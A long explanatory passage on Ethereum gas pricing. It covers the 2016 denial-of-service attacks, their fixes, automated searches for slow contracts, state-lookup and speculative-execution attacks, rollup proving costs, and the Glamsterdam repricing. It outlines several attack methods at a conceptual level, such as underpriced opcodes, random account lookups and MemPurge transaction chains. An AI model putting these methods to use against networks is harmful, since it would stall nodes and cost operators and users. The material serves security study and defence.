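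The higher price of CALL created a problem for contracts already in use. Many contracts calculated how much gas to pass on by taking what they had left and subtracting 40, the old price of a call. With a price of 700, they would have asked for more gas than they had, and the EVM treated that as an error. Without a further change, Buterin wrote, every existing contract that made calls would have stopped working. (Later price increases did break some contracts.)

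*EIP-150* therefore changed what happens when a contract tries to pass on too much gas in a call to another contract. The EVM first deducts the gas for the call itself, then passes on at most 63/64 of what remains. If a contract has 64,700 gas left and tries to pass on all of it, the EVM deducts 700 for the call, gives 63,000 to the second contract and keeps 1,000 for the first. Even if the second contract uses all its gas, the first still has 1,000 left to finish with.

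The same rule limits how deeply calls can nest. The EVM allowed up to 1,024 calls inside one another and made any further call fail. An attacker could go almost to this depth before calling someone else's contract, so that the contract's own calls, such as a payment to a customer, failed for no fault of its own. Under the new rule, each level gets at most 63/64 of the gas that the level above it had. After 340 levels this leaves

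(63/64)^340 = 0.47%

of the original gas, even before the charge of 700 for each call. Buterin gave about 340 as the practical maximum. To reach 1,024 levels, a transaction would need more than 400 billion gas.

He also expected this to weaken attacks in which each nested call made a node do work in proportion to the number of calls already open. The total work in such an attack grew with the square of the depth, so reducing the depth from 1,024 to 340 makes the worst case about nine times smaller.

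### The second fork and the clean-up

The attacks resumed within a day of the first fork. According to CoinDesk's *Ethereum Forks But Blockchain Attacks Keep On Coming* (2016), the attacker now kept reactivating existing empty accounts. A milder attack used another mispriced opcode to make blocks take one to three seconds. This was probably EXP, the exponentiation opcode, because the second fork raised its gas cost. Jameson Lopp, then an engineer at BitGo, wondered "how many hard forks it will take to plug all the holes".

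The second fork followed on 22 November, at block 2,675,000. Among other changes, it limited a contract's code to 24,576 bytes (Jameson, 2016, *Hard Fork No. 4*). Until then, contracts could be very long, but loading one took the same amount of gas whatever its length, so an attacker could have made nodes load huge contracts over and over.

The most urgent change was to remove the empty accounts. Under *EIP-161* (Wood, 2016), an account is empty if it has no code, no ether and a nonce of zero. The nonce counts the transactions an account has sent or the contracts it has created. Transactions can no longer create empty accounts. If a transaction touches an existing empty account, for example by sending it zero ether, nodes delete the account when the transaction ends.

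Somebody therefore had to touch all 19 million accounts. An earlier draft, *EIP-158* (Buterin, 2016), included an option for nodes to delete 1,000 empty accounts per block automatically, which would have cleared them all in about 19,000 blocks. Instead, Buterin sent transactions to the attacker's accounts in bulk. By the figures in his draft, touching an account took 700 gas, or 350 with a refund, so removing the accounts used several times as much gas as the attacker had used to create them.

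Buterin also pointed out that the clean-up would be too cheap. Changing an account normally cost at least 5,000 gas, but deleting an empty one cost 700 or less, so blocks would take longer to process until all the empty accounts were gone.

The clean-up split the chain two days after the fork. According to ethos.dev, about 4 million accounts had been deleted by then. A transaction that had touched some of the remaining accounts ran out of gas, so nodes had to undo all its changes, including the deletions. Parity restored the accounts, but Geth left them deleted because of a fault in its journal, the feature meant to protect it against the attacks. From block 2,686,351, Geth and Parity nodes held different ledgers and followed different chains.

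Buterin (2016), in *Security alert [11/24/2016]*, reported that miners had added about 165 blocks to Geth's chain before most of them abandoned it, losing the rewards and fees. Geth's developers released a corrected version. According to ethos.dev, someone had asked during the discussion of *EIP-158* whether the deletions would stand if the transaction failed. Wood's text was originally unclear on this, and an amendment after the split made clear that nodes must undo the deletions when a transaction fails.

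Buterin (2016) announced in *Ethereum Research Update* that by 4 December the clean-up was complete and miners were raising the gas limit to 4 million. But he had overlooked 196 empty accounts that other people had created by accident. *EIP-4747*, a proposal to simplify the rules, reports that they survived until block 14,049,881, more than five years later.

The attacks also remain part of Ethereum's history, which a new node must replay to verify the whole chain itself. In 2019, the Ethereum Foundation's *Geth v1.9.0* still mentioned as an achievement that Geth's memory use now stayed stable while it processed the attack blocks.

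### Two node programs

Having more than one node program helped Ethereum in September and harmed it in November. Softpedia's *Ethereum Network Under Computational DDoS Attack* called the choice of programs an important reason for the network's survival. The claim is most convincing for the memory crash, because miners could switch to a program without the bug. Having a choice helped less against the EXTCODESIZE attack, since Parity nodes had to look up the same accounts, and Buterin's emergency settings covered both programs. Most nodes did not switch. In early October, nearly 7,000 nodes ran Geth and about 900 ran Parity.

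The split of 24 November was the kind of failure that had led Nakamoto to oppose a second version of Bitcoin's software in 2010. If all nodes had run Geth, they would have made the same mistake and stayed on one chain. But they would also all have been vulnerable to the September crash, with no other program to keep the network running.

### Why a limit on gas is not a limit on time

A gas limit caps the units of gas a program can use, but its running time also depends on how long nodes take to do the work each unit covers. According to *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (Yang, Murray and colleagues, 2019), the Ethereum Foundation originally timed each opcode on a test machine and set gas costs so that one unit stood for about one microsecond.

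Suppose an opcode costs g gas and takes t microseconds. Its ratio of time to price is t/g. Let r be the highest such ratio of any opcode. A program with a gas limit of G can then take at most

r × G microseconds.

An attacker can get close to this maximum by using the worst opcode almost exclusively, even if the other opcodes are sensibly priced and ordinary programs run quickly.

In September 2016, a million gas spent on EXTCODESIZE took 20 to 60 seconds to execute, or 20 to 60 microseconds per gas. The intended rate was about one microsecond per gas. Raising the opcode's gas cost 35-fold, from 20 to 700, reduced the execution time to between 0.6 and 1.7 microseconds per gas, close to the target.

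A wrong gas price is dangerous only if it is too low compared with the prices of other opcodes. Chen and colleagues ran opcodes 50 million times each on a desktop computer. Division took 10.4 seconds, while SDIV, which divides numbers that may be negative, took 45 seconds. Both cost 5 gas, so SDIV took more than four times as long per gas, but that was still only about 0.18 microseconds. An attacker would have gained nothing by choosing SDIV over an opcode that read from disk.

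Disk-reading opcodes are hard to price because their speed depends on whether the data is already in memory. Yang and colleagues replayed Ethereum's transactions up to block 4.7 million and analysed those made after EIP-150. On a powerful server, SLOAD took an average of 0.92 microseconds per gas, near the target, but the median was only 0.03 because most reads were very fast and a few were very slow. A fixed price high enough for the slow reads would overcharge nearly everyone, while a price based on the average would let an attacker underpay by reading data that is not in memory.

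BLOCKHASH, which fetches the hash of a recent block, was a worse case. It averaged 34 microseconds per gas on the server, within the range of the EXTCODESIZE attack, although the median was again low, at 0.11. The measurements came from a node program written in C++, not from Geth or Parity, so the same opcode may have been harmless on most nodes. The highest time per gas depends on the node program and the machine as well as on the gas prices.

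Chen and colleagues concluded that fixed gas charges may always be too low for some opcode, because the resources an opcode uses depend on conditions that keep changing. They proposed that the EVM should automatically charge more for an opcode when programs use it much more often than before. This would have made 50,000 EXTCODESIZE calls in a block very expensive, and in their tests it added little to the gas that ordinary users paid. But a contract's gas use would then depend partly on what other people were doing, so its author could not work it out in advance. Ethereum kept fixed charges, and as the state grew, 700 gas for EXTCODESIZE became too little again, as Swende and Szilagyi (2021) later disclosed in *Dodging a bullet*.

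## Automated searches for programs that cost more than they pay for

The 2016 attacker exploited one underpriced opcode after another, and Ethereum's developers corrected the prices afterwards. *Broken Metre*, a paper by Perez and Livshits presented in 2020, automated the search for such weaknesses. Its genetic algorithm produced contracts that fit into a single block and kept a node busy for 93 seconds, when a new block arrived about every 13 seconds.

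### Measuring time against gas

Perez and Livshits first replayed ten weeks of transactions from early 2018 on a rented machine with four processor cores. They used a modified copy of aleth, a node program written in C++, which timed each instruction. The last column divides the average time by the gas cost:

| Opcode | Gas | Average time (microseconds) | Microseconds per gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP | about 51 | 0.29 | 0.006 |
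| MUL | 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| DIV | 5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| BALANCE | 400 | 762 | 1.9 |
| SLOAD | 200 | 514 | 2.6 |
| BLOCKHASH | 20 | 768 | 38 |

The intended rate was one microsecond of execution per gas. Arithmetic opcodes varied in how long they took per gas, but they were always far below that rate, so only the opcodes that read from disk were dangerous. Large test contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the data they read was already in memory. Running 16 full blocks of other contracts was enough to replace that data, so an attacker did not have to wait long before it had to be read from disk again.

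Gas also tracked some resources much more closely than others. Its correlation with newly allocated storage was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, but its correlation with processor time was only 0.51. Perez and Livshits suspected that a contract could use little gas and still run slowly if it read a lot and stored nothing new.

### Breeding slow contracts

An automated search needs a score. If a program p uses g(p) gas and takes t(p) seconds, the score was

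f(p) = g(p) / t(p),

the gas processed per second, and the search looked for the lowest value. The EVM has roughly 100 opcodes and the programs were about 4,000 instructions long, which allows around 10^8000 combinations. Perez and Livshits therefore used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding:

1. It writes random programs, choosing slow opcodes more often than fast ones.
2. It runs each program and calculates its score.
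3. It makes new programs by joining parts of existing ones, and occasionally replaces an instruction.
4. It repeats the process with the new generation.

A program that fails immediately uses little computing time, so the algorithm had to avoid errors. It cut two programs only at points where their stacks had the same height. It replaced an instruction only with one that popped no more items from the stack than the original and pushed the same number. The programs did not have to do anything useful. They contained no loops because the algorithm could repeat slow code instead, so removing JUMP from the EVM would not have stopped this attack.

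Ordinary transactions ran at about 20 million gas per second on the test machine. The first generation of programs already ran at only 1.25 million. The rate levelled off near 110,000 after about 200 generations, and the slowest block, in generation 243, took 93 seconds to use 9.9 million gas, almost 190 times slower than normal. Most of the search time went into running the programs, which took no more than about 93 seconds a generation, so the whole search would have taken little more than six hours.

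The slowest block took about 9 microseconds per gas, compared with 20 to 60 in the EXTCODESIZE attack of 2016. The higher gas costs had helped, but blocks could now hold twice as much gas.

The algorithm had learned only from aleth, yet its contracts also slowed the two most popular node programs. These are the times for 10 million gas:

| Node program | Seconds |
|---|---|
| aleth | 93.6 |
| Geth | 75.6 |
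| Parity | 47.1 |
| Parity on a faster machine | 18.2 |
| Geth with improved storage access | 3.3 |

Disk access took nearly all the time. Perez and Livshits estimated that it would have cost about $0.74 a block to stop Geth nodes on ordinary hardware from keeping up. A miner could have done it without paying fees by adding such transactions to its own blocks at a gas price of zero, and gained a head start while its competitors checked them. Poinsot later worried that Bitcoin miners could have the same motive.

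### A price that went out of date

ChainSecurity's *Ethereum State Problems* (2021) reports that when the company reproduced these results, some of the contracts were slow in one block and fast in another, depending on what the node had in memory. The algorithm had apparently optimized some programs for its own test conditions.

The auditors found that looking up random addresses was simpler and worked more reliably. Almost none of these addresses belong to an account, so the node is unlikely to have the answer in memory and has to search its database to find that nothing is there. Two security researchers, Hubert Ritzdorf and Matthias Egli, worked with Perez on a report to the Ethereum Foundation in October 2019. The Foundation replied within a day and later paid a $5,000 reward.

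Ethereum keeps its accounts in a tree, and a node finds an account by following a path from the root. According to Swende and Szilagyi, this took eight or nine database lookups by 2021, each of which could need several disk reads. The tree became denser with every new account, so finding an account took longer while the gas cost stayed the same.

The researchers measured how long 10 million gas of such lookups took. The lookups took about 70 seconds on Geth and 90 on Parity with EXTCODEHASH, which fetches the hash of a contract's code and cost 400 gas at the time, and about 38 and 50 seconds with EXTCODESIZE, which cost 700. Ignoring the few other instructions involved, 10 million gas pays for 25,000 lookups at the lower price and about 14,300 at the higher one. Both opcodes therefore took roughly 2.7 milliseconds per lookup on Geth and 3.5 on Parity, and the totals differed only because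 of the price.

In 2016 the new price of 700 gas had brought EXTCODESIZE close to the target of one microsecond per gas. By 2019 it was at 4 to 5. (The machines were different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

An upgrade in December 2019 raised the price of EXTCODEHASH and BALANCE to 700 gas and that of SLOAD to 800, but ChainSecurity found that a block could still take more than 30 seconds. The developers were reluctant to keep raising prices for everyone because the upgrade had already broken some contracts.

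The developers next proposed charging a penalty whenever a lookup found no account, but Szilagyi found a way around it. A node must search for an account to determine that it does not exist. If an attacker makes the lookup inside a nested call with too little gas for the penalty, the call fails only after the node has done the search, and the outer contract can then start another call. This limited how large a penalty could usefully be, and they abandoned the proposal.

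They eventually combined two remedies. The first, which Geth's developers added in March 2020, was a snapshot, a second copy of the state stored as a flat list. It takes up about 25 GB of additional disk space and lets a node go directly to an account's entry, however many accounts there are. Adding it changed no gas prices, so it could not break any contracts.

The second was EIP-2929, which took effect with the Berlin upgrade on 15 April 2021. It raised the gas price of accessing "cold" data, which a transaction has not used before, but not "warm" data, which it has. This pricing matches the work more closely, since a node that has just read something from disk can keep it in memory for the rest of the transaction. Honest users' total gas costs rose by less than 1%, whereas random lookups are almost always cold, so the higher price applies to nearly all of them.

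Swende and Szilagyi published rough times for 25 million gas of the attack on Geth:

| | Without snapshot | With snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Before Berlin | 14.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| After Berlin | 3.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The new prices made the attack about five times less effective, and the snapshot made it about ten times less effective. The snapshot is also the more lasting remedy. Swende and Szilagyi expected the state to keep growing under the new prices, which would make blocks slower and slower for nodes without a snapshot.

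They disclosed the weakness in May 2021, nineteen months after the report. It had been an "open secret" among developers for much of that time. Filling a block with the attack would have cost only about 1.5 ether at the prices they assumed, but nobody appears to have tried it on the main network.

### Work that nobody pays for

A correct gas price protects nodes only if someone pays it. The soft fork proposed after the theft from The DAO would have made nodes run transactions that could never enter a block or pay a fee. In *Speculative Denial-of-Service Attacks in Ethereum*, Yaish, Qin and colleagues found the same problem in rules that some validators had adopted on their own.

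In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from. Many validators, and the specialised companies that assemble blocks for them, then refused transactions involving its addresses. They could not recognise every such transaction without running it, because a contract may compute the address it sends coins to only as it runs.

Yaish and colleagues wrote a contract that behaved differently depending on who ran it. If the validator observed the sanctions, the contract did a full block's worth of work and then tried to pay a sanctioned address, so the validator had to throw the transaction away. Otherwise, the contract stopped almost immediately and used 23,628 gas, only 12.5% more than a simple payment.

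They tested this on a private network with a 64-core machine as the victim. Checking one of the transactions took 0.1 seconds, so about 120 would fill the 12 seconds between blocks. With 140, the victim could not include a single honest transaction in any of the test's 100 blocks. For a four-core machine using fewer threads, 80 were enough.

The attack did not need an underpriced opcode. The victim processed 30 million gas in 0.1 seconds, or about 0.003 microseconds per gas, 300 times faster than the intended rate. The test network held almost no data, so reading it was very quick. Correcting opcode prices, or updating them as the state grew, would not have helped. The validator needed a way to refuse the transaction without running it, or to charge for the attempt.

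The attacker pays only when a validator that ignores the sanctions includes the transactions. Let D be the cost of publishing the contract, F the fee for one included transaction, n the number of transactions and a the share of validators that observe the sanctions. For one block, the expected cost is at most

D + F × n × (1 − a).

With the high gas prices that Yaish and colleagues assumed, D was $27.13 and F was $5.30. About 53% of blocks came from compliant validators, which gives

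27.13 + 5.30 × 140 × 0.47 = $376.

The attacker would pay about $770 if no validators observed the sanctions, and only the $27.13 if all did. At the same prices, a single transaction that did and paid for a full block's worth of work, like those in *Broken Metre*, would have cost $6,741.

A second attack, MemPurge, pushes other people's transactions out of a node's list of transactions waiting for a block. Geth's list holds 5,120 by default, and displacing all of them by offering higher fees would have cost about $24,000. MemPurge instead sends chains of transactions, each chain from a single account. The first transaction in a chain empties the account, so the rest can never run and the attacker never pays for them. At best, an attacker would pay for 79 transactions instead of 5,056. On nodes' actual lists from April 2023, one chain displaced about 21 transactions on average.

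The Ethereum Foundation and Flashbots, a company that builds blocks, acknowledged the problems and paid rewards. Yaish and colleagues report that Geth's developers had already fixed two earlier attacks on the waiting list, but name no adopted fix for their own attacks. They propose letting transactions list in advance every address they will use. A transaction that touched any other address would stop, and its sender would pay for the work done so far. A validator could then read the list and refuse the transaction. However, honest users may not know all the addresses in advance, since these can depend on what other people do first.

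They also suggested limiting the gas of a single transaction, which Ethereum has done since December 2025. With a limit of about 16.8 million gas instead of 30 million, an attacker would need nearly twice as many transactions to cause the same amount of work. The attack would cost more, but the validator would still have to do the work without knowing whether anyone would pay for it.

### Blocks that are easy to run and hard to prove

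Andresen's ideal in 2014 was a system in which nodes check one short proof instead of repeating a computation. Some rollups, separate networks that run transactions and record the results on Ethereum, now work this way. But producing the proof takes far more computation than running the transactions.

Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues (2025), in *Unaligned Incentives*, examined what happens when rollups charge for this work at Ethereum's gas prices. They measured it in cycles, the steps of a simulated processor that the proof has to cover:

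| Operation | What it does | Gas | Cycles | Cycles per gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE | creates a contract | 32,000 | 1,680 | 0.05 |
| SSTORE | stores a value | 21,000 | 4,928 | 0.23 |
| JUMPDEST | marks a place to jump to | 1 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| MODEXP | a built-in function for powers of large numbers | 200 | 592,345 | 2,962 |

Operations that add to the state burden an ordinary node most, but they are among those that need the least proving work per unit of gas. A node does almost nothing when it runs JUMPDEST, but the proof must still account for it. No single gas charge can be right for both running and proving an operation.

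An average Ethereum block took about 320 seconds to prove on one graphics processor. For a block full of MODEXP, Chaliasos and colleagues estimated 30,575 seconds, or eight and a half hours. This would delay the rollup's final results by 94 times the normal proving time. The proof would cost about $43 to produce, while the fees came to $0.80.

This estimate should be treated with some caution because the software crashed after less than three hours, and they calculated the rest from the number of cycles, which is an unreliable guide to time. A block of SHA256 hashes had more cycles than a block of BN_PAIRING, another cryptographic function, but took 1,501 seconds to prove, while the BN_PAIRING block took 3,966. The BN_PAIRING proof took about twelve times the normal time and was the longest they completed. Measurements of single opcodes also failed to predict the results for whole blocks.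 JUMPDEST needed 1,040 cycles per gas when measured as a single opcode, but a block of JUMPDESTs needed only about 25, as did some ordinary blocks.

Every rollup examined was open to this attack or to another, in which an attacker sends cheap transactions full of random data to use up the rollup's space for publishing data on Ethereum. All the teams adopted at least one of the suggested defences. ZKsync Era already had its own gas prices, based on proving costs, which protect it better but may break contracts written for Ethereum's prices. Polygon zkEVM charged users the actual cost of the proof, so they could not know the fee beforehand.

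Chaliasos and colleagues favour separate prices for running a transaction, publishing its data and proving it. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) supports this with measurements of real use, which show that the mix of resources programs consume changes over time and differs between Ethereum and the rollups. Prices copied from one network therefore suit another badly. Separate prices would still need updating, and proving costs also vary between proof systems.

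### An optimiser needs only a score

The algorithm in *Broken Metre* found attacks using only a list of opcodes, a clock and a score that rewarded slow programs, with no built-in description of an attack.

A score can also favour slow programs by accident. Suppose that in 2018 someone used a program to write contracts with the lowest possible gas costs. A contract that needs the hash of a recent block can fetch it with BLOCKHASH for 20 gas or use SLOAD to read a stored copy for 200. The program would use BLOCKHASH and save 180 gas, although by Perez and Livshits' averages BLOCKHASH took nodes 50% longer to run than SLOAD. Any tool that minimises gas will favour underpriced instructions, whether or not its author is honest, and the more people use such tools, the more of these instructions nodes will have to run.

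Such a tool would seldom find the very slowest programs, because it looks for low cost, not long running times. A system rewarded for a validator's profits might come closer to finding them. If delaying competitors raises those profits, as Perez and Livshits argue it can, along with Yaish and colleagues, slow programs score higher even though nobody asked for them. Slow blocks also occur without any optimiser. EthProofs, a project that measures proving times, has found ordinary blocks that happened to be very slow to prove.

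Language models already assist with similar searches. *LLAMA* (2025) uses one to write the first test inputs for a contract, which an evolutionary algorithm then varies, much as Perez and Livshits varied their programs. It looks for security flaws, so it gives higher scores to inputs that reach new parts of the code (a later section covers AI systems that search for thefts). A similar search could find mispriced operations by scoring time per gas instead. A language model might need fewer attempts than random breeding, since it can read the node software and guess which operations are slow, but this is a conjecture.

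Defenders can use the same methods. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of zkEVMs Using LLM-Guided Constraint Synthesis* (2026) uses language models to help check that the software behind a proof carries out each opcode correctly, including its gas charge. A proof can be valid even when that software has charged the wrong amount. The search in *Broken Metre* needed six hours on a rented machine in 2019, so developers could also run a similar one on every new release and price list. They would have to repeat it on different machines and with a realistic state, because a program that is fast in the test may be slow on someone else's node.

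## Gas price changes that break contracts already in use

A new gas price applies to every contract on Ethereum, including those published years ago that no one can edit. Raising an opcode's price can break contracts that relied on it being low, while lowering it can expose contracts to theft if only the high price kept them safe. In January 2019, Ethereum's developers learned of a theft risk of this kind less than two days before the Constantinople upgrade was due.

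### A discount that removed a protection

*EIP-1283* (Tang, 2018), one of the proposals in Constantinople, proposed a discount on SSTORE, the opcode that changes a stored value. At the time, every change cost at least 5,000 gas, even if a contract changed the same value several times in one transaction. But a node can hold the intermediate values in memory and write only the last one to disk. *EIP-1283* would therefore have charged the full price for the first change and 200 gas for each later one, with a refund if the value returned to its original state.

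Suppose Alice sends Bob five tokens and Bob sends five to Carol, all in one transaction. The contract changes four balances, which cost 20,000 gas at the old prices. Under EIP-1283, the first change to each person's balance costs 5,000 and the second change to Bob's costs 200. Bob's balance is then back at its original value, which earns a refund of 4,800. The total is

3 × 5,000 + 200 − 4,800 = 10,400 gas.

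The discount matched the gas charge much more closely to the work done. Tang expected many contracts to use less gas and none to use more. Even locks against reentrancy would have used less gas, because a lock sets a stored value and then resets it.

On 15 January 2019, ChainSecurity's *Constantinople enables new Reentrancy Attack* (2019) described a contract that the discount would make unsafe. The contract holds deposits for pairs of people. Each pair agrees on a percentage, and the contract pays that share to the first person and the rest to the second, using `transfer`. An attacker who controls both accounts of a pair with a deposit of 10 ether could do the following in one transaction:

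1. Set the first account's share to 100%.
2. Ask for the payout. The contract sets the pair's deposit to zero and sends 10 ether to the first account, which is itself a contract.
3. Have the first account call back and change its share to 0%.
4. Let the payout continue. The contract looks up the share again and sends the second account the rest, which is now 100% of 10 ether.

The attacker receives 20 ether, 10 of them from other people's deposits. The contract sets the deposit to zero before paying, as auditors advise, but it reads the share twice.

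At the old prices, the attacker could not complete the third step, changing the share again, because only 1,600 gas of the stipend remained after calling back. Under EIP-1283, that change would have cost 200 gas because the attacker had changed the share earlier in the transaction.

Nine hours after ChainSecurity's report, developers and companies decided to postpone the upgrade. Jameson, who announced the decision, said researchers had found no vulnerable contract in use but did not have time to rule one out. Everyone running a node had to change its software or settings again before the next evening.

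In the following days, ChainSecurity and others searched for contracts in which one function makes a call and then relies on a stored value that another function can change for less than 1,600 gas. They inspected several hundred matches by hand. In most of them, only a privileged user such as the owner could carry out the attack. One contract, published at four addresses, was truly vulnerable. The search covered only one pattern of attack, so other contracts may have been at risk.

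As ChainSecurity concluded, any change to the EVM's behaviour alters the meaning of all deployed contracts. It also concluded that developers must avoid such changes, but following that rule strictly would have left EXTCODESIZE at 20 gas in 2016, with nodes taking up to a minute to check a block.

Constantinople went ahead in February without the discount. *EIP-2200* (Tang, 2019) brought it back and added a rule that SSTORE fails if the contract has 2,300 gas or less remaining. A contract that receives ether by `transfer` therefore can't change any stored value, however little gas a change requires. Tang also considered charging at least 2,300 gas for repeated changes, which would have defeated much of the purpose of the discount, and reducing the stipend, which would have made it almost useless. The new rule was the better solution because the protection no longer depended on how much gas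 SSTORE happened to require.

### Reading storage becomes more expensive

The December 2019 upgrade that introduced the repaired discount also raised a gas price, which caused the opposite problem. *EIP-1884* (Swende, 2019) increased the cost of SLOAD, which reads a stored value, from 200 gas to 800. Swende had measured the time nodes spent on SLOAD relative to its price. On his scale, the 2016 increase had cut the figure from about 67 to 23, but by block 7 million it had climbed to about 150. Quadrupling the price would bring it down to around 40, but he expected it to rise again as the state grew.

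A contract that received ether by `transfer` still had only 2,300 gas. The NEXXO token sale read three stored values whenever a payment arrived: its start date, its end date and whether the owners had stopped it. The cost of these reads rose from 600 gas to 2,400, so a payment by `transfer` would fail. Buyers could still take part by sending more gas. A contract by Aragon, which makes software for online organisations, exceeded the limit by as little as 8 gas.

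*Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security*, a post by the security company Dedaub, estimated how many contracts had this problem. Dedaub analysed more than 20 million deployed contracts without running them. For each one, its software found the path that used the least gas through the code that runs when ether arrives. If that path fitted within 2,300 gas at the old prices but not at the new ones, the contract was highly likely to fail. This was true of over 800 contracts. A broader search that considered other paths found about 7,000 that might fail, although many of these were false alarms.

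Dedaub also noticed that the upgrade made it about seven times cheaper, on average, to disable a contract by adding entries to a list until processing the list takes more gas than a block allows. An attacker would pay less to add entries that the victim would then pay more to read. About 15,000 contracts might be open to this attack.

Swende pointed out that Ethereum had changed these prices before, which should have warned programmers against relying on them. This is a little harsh on people who used `transfer`, because Solidity had fixed the amount at 2,300 gas for them and security experts had recommended the command.

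One participant in the developers' discussion of *EIP 1884* wanted to drop the proposal if better node software could solve the problem, writing that "Changing EVM rules breaks the immutability of smart contracts". Better software later solved much of it, but Geth's snapshot was still an experimental option in 2020 and became standard only in March 2021. The prices that EIP 1884 introduced in December 2019 were also too low. According to *EIP-2929*, which proposed the next increase, the worst transactions took 20 to 80 seconds, and the increase would reduce that to roughly 7 to 27 seconds.

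### What Glamsterdam charges for

Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, changes many gas prices at once so that blocks can hold more transactions. The block gas limit is about 60 million, and *What is the Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade?*, a guide from the software company Formo, gives 200 million as the goal. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *glamsterdam-devnet-11 spec*, developers planned a short-lived test network in September 2026 to try that increase.

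One underpriced operation can slow a whole block, as happened in 2016, so it can hold down the block gas limit for everyone. *Repricings*, an opinion piece by Dietrichs and a co-author (2025), says developers had until then coped by finding the slowest operation, improving the software that ran it, and raising the limit until the next operation became the obstacle. Correcting the prices deals with many operations at once. An Ethereum Foundation analysis found that access to the state of large contracts, mostly to change stored values, would prevent any increase beyond 100 million gas.

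Two proposals cover the state. *EIP-8038* (Silva, Ng and Dietrichs, 2025) sets prices for the work of reading and changing it, and *EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) charges for adding to it. These are the prices for data that a transaction has not used before:

| Operation | Gas now | New gas for execution | New gas for state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account's ether | 2,600 | 3,000 | 0 |
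| Look up the size of a contract's code | 2,600 | 3,100 | 0 |
| Read a stored value | 2,100 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Change a stored value | 5,000 | 12,100 | 0 |
| Store a value where there was none | 22,100 | 12,100 | 97,920 |
| Publish a 24 KB contract, without its setup code | 4,947,200 | 16,608 | 37,784,880 |

The second row is EXTCODESIZE, the opcode that the attacker of 2016 used for 20 gas. It will cost 155 times as much.

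Silva, Ng and Dietrichs found the new execution prices by running test blocks that repeated one operation different numbers of times and calculating how much time each repetition added. The test state was as large as the main network's in March 2026. The slowest node program generally determined the price, unless its developers could make it faster. The three converted time into gas at 75 million gas per second, so 40 microseconds of work costs 3,000 gas. At this rate a block of 200 million gas takes about 2.7 seconds, compared with 200 seconds at Ethereum's original rate of one microsecond per gas.

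Arithmetic and other pure computation keep their old gas prices. *EIP-8007* (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025), an overview of the price changes, reports that these operations are already fast enough. The Glamsterdam upgrade makes each block list the state it touches, which lets nodes run transactions in parallel.

### A separate meter for new state

A node has to keep each new account on disk, so the burden lasts longer than the one-time delay from a slow block. By January 2026 the state took up about 390 GiB on a Geth node (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). When the block limit rose from 30 to 60 million gas, the state's daily growth rose from 105 MiB to 326 MiB, or about 116 GiB a year. If growth rises in proportion to the limit, it will reach 387 GiB a year at 200 million gas. At that rate, nodes would pass 650 GiB, where their performance starts to suffer, in about eight months.

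Silva, Perez and colleagues chose a price that would hold growth to 120 GiB a year at a limit of 150 million gas. Ethereum raises its fees when blocks are more than half full, so over time a block can use about 75 million gas for new state. With 2,628,000 blocks a year, this gives

75,000,000 × 2,628,000 / 128,849,018,880 bytes ≈ 1,530 gas a byte.

A new stored value takes 64 bytes and costs 97,920 gas, while a new account takes 120 bytes and costs 183,600 gas. Both work out to 1,530 gas per byte. Until now, a byte has cost about 200 to 313 gas, depending on how a contract created it.

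With a single meter, the limit of 16,777,216 gas per transaction would have restricted a new contract to about 7.5 KB at these prices, after allowing for the account and 5 million gas of setup code. The limit exists to keep the running time short, and storing more bytes for years does not make a transaction run longer, so EIP-8037 applies the limit to execution gas alone.

Each block also has separate totals for execution and state gas, and each total must stay below the block limit. Suppose the limit is 200 million and the transactions use 150 million gas for execution and 120 million for state. With a single meter, the total would be 270 million, which exceeds the limit. With two meters, the transactions fit and the block counts as using 150 million, though their senders still pay for all 270 million. Developers can therefore make new state expensive without reducing the room for other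 work.

The second meter limits long-run state growth to about 160 GiB a year at a block limit of 200 million gas. Actual growth within that limit depends on what users are willing to pay. A participant in the forum discussion of *EIP-8037* warned that nobody knows how strongly users will react to the higher price, so the state might still grow faster than before.

### Contracts that measure their own gas

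The two meters complicate matters for contracts because a sender still sets only one gas limit. Any gas above 16,777,216 goes into a reserve that can be used only for new state. Transactions with lower limits have no reserve, so their state charges come out of the ordinary gas.

If a contract creates a stored value and deletes it again in the same transaction, nothing permanent remains, and the EVM returns the 97,920 gas immediately. A contract can therefore have more gas after an operation than before it. Suppose it has 500,000 gas when it deletes the value. Deleting costs 100 gas, so it then has 597,820. If it calculates the gas used by subtracting, it gets

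500,000 − 597,820 = −97,820.

If a subtraction would go below zero, a contract that checks its arithmetic stops with an error, but without that check the result wraps round to an enormous number, much as happened in Bitcoin's 2010 value overflow. Some services combine several users' operations in one transaction and use this kind of subtraction to work out what each user owes. Silva, Perez and colleagues acknowledge that contracts already deployed with such metering "cannot be fixed".

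### Replaying old transactions

To find out what would break, the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) used transactions from Ethereum's history. The researchers ran them again at the new prices and sorted the outcomes into four groups:

- The transaction runs exactly as before. The large majority are in this group.
- It succeeds, but uses a different amount of gas or differs in some other detail.
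- It runs out of gas at its original limit and succeeds with a higher one.
- It fails even with a much higher limit.

A transaction that stores one new value will need 110,020 gas in total, so it will fail if the wallet still limits it to 100,000. Updating the wallet solves this. But if a contract's code always passes exactly 10,000 gas to another contract that changes a stored value, the call will fail because the change will need 12,100, and the sender can't raise the amount passed.

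Signed transactions can also contain a gas limit that nobody can change. To publish a widely used tool at the same address on every network, developers send an identical transaction, signed in advance with a limit of 100,000 gas. That transaction will not work on new networks that start with Glamsterdam's prices. Main-network users are unaffected because the tool is already published there. Bitcoin has a similar problem with signed transactions that people may have stored away.

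Replaying past transactions is more reliable than Dedaub's method for actions people have already taken, because it produces the actual result. But it cannot test a function that nobody has called yet. It also would not have revealed the danger in Constantinople, because the attack could not yet succeed and so nobody had tried it. The Ethereum Foundation sensibly asks developers to review any code with fixed gas amounts, even if their contract is not on its list.

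### Keeping the specification or revising it

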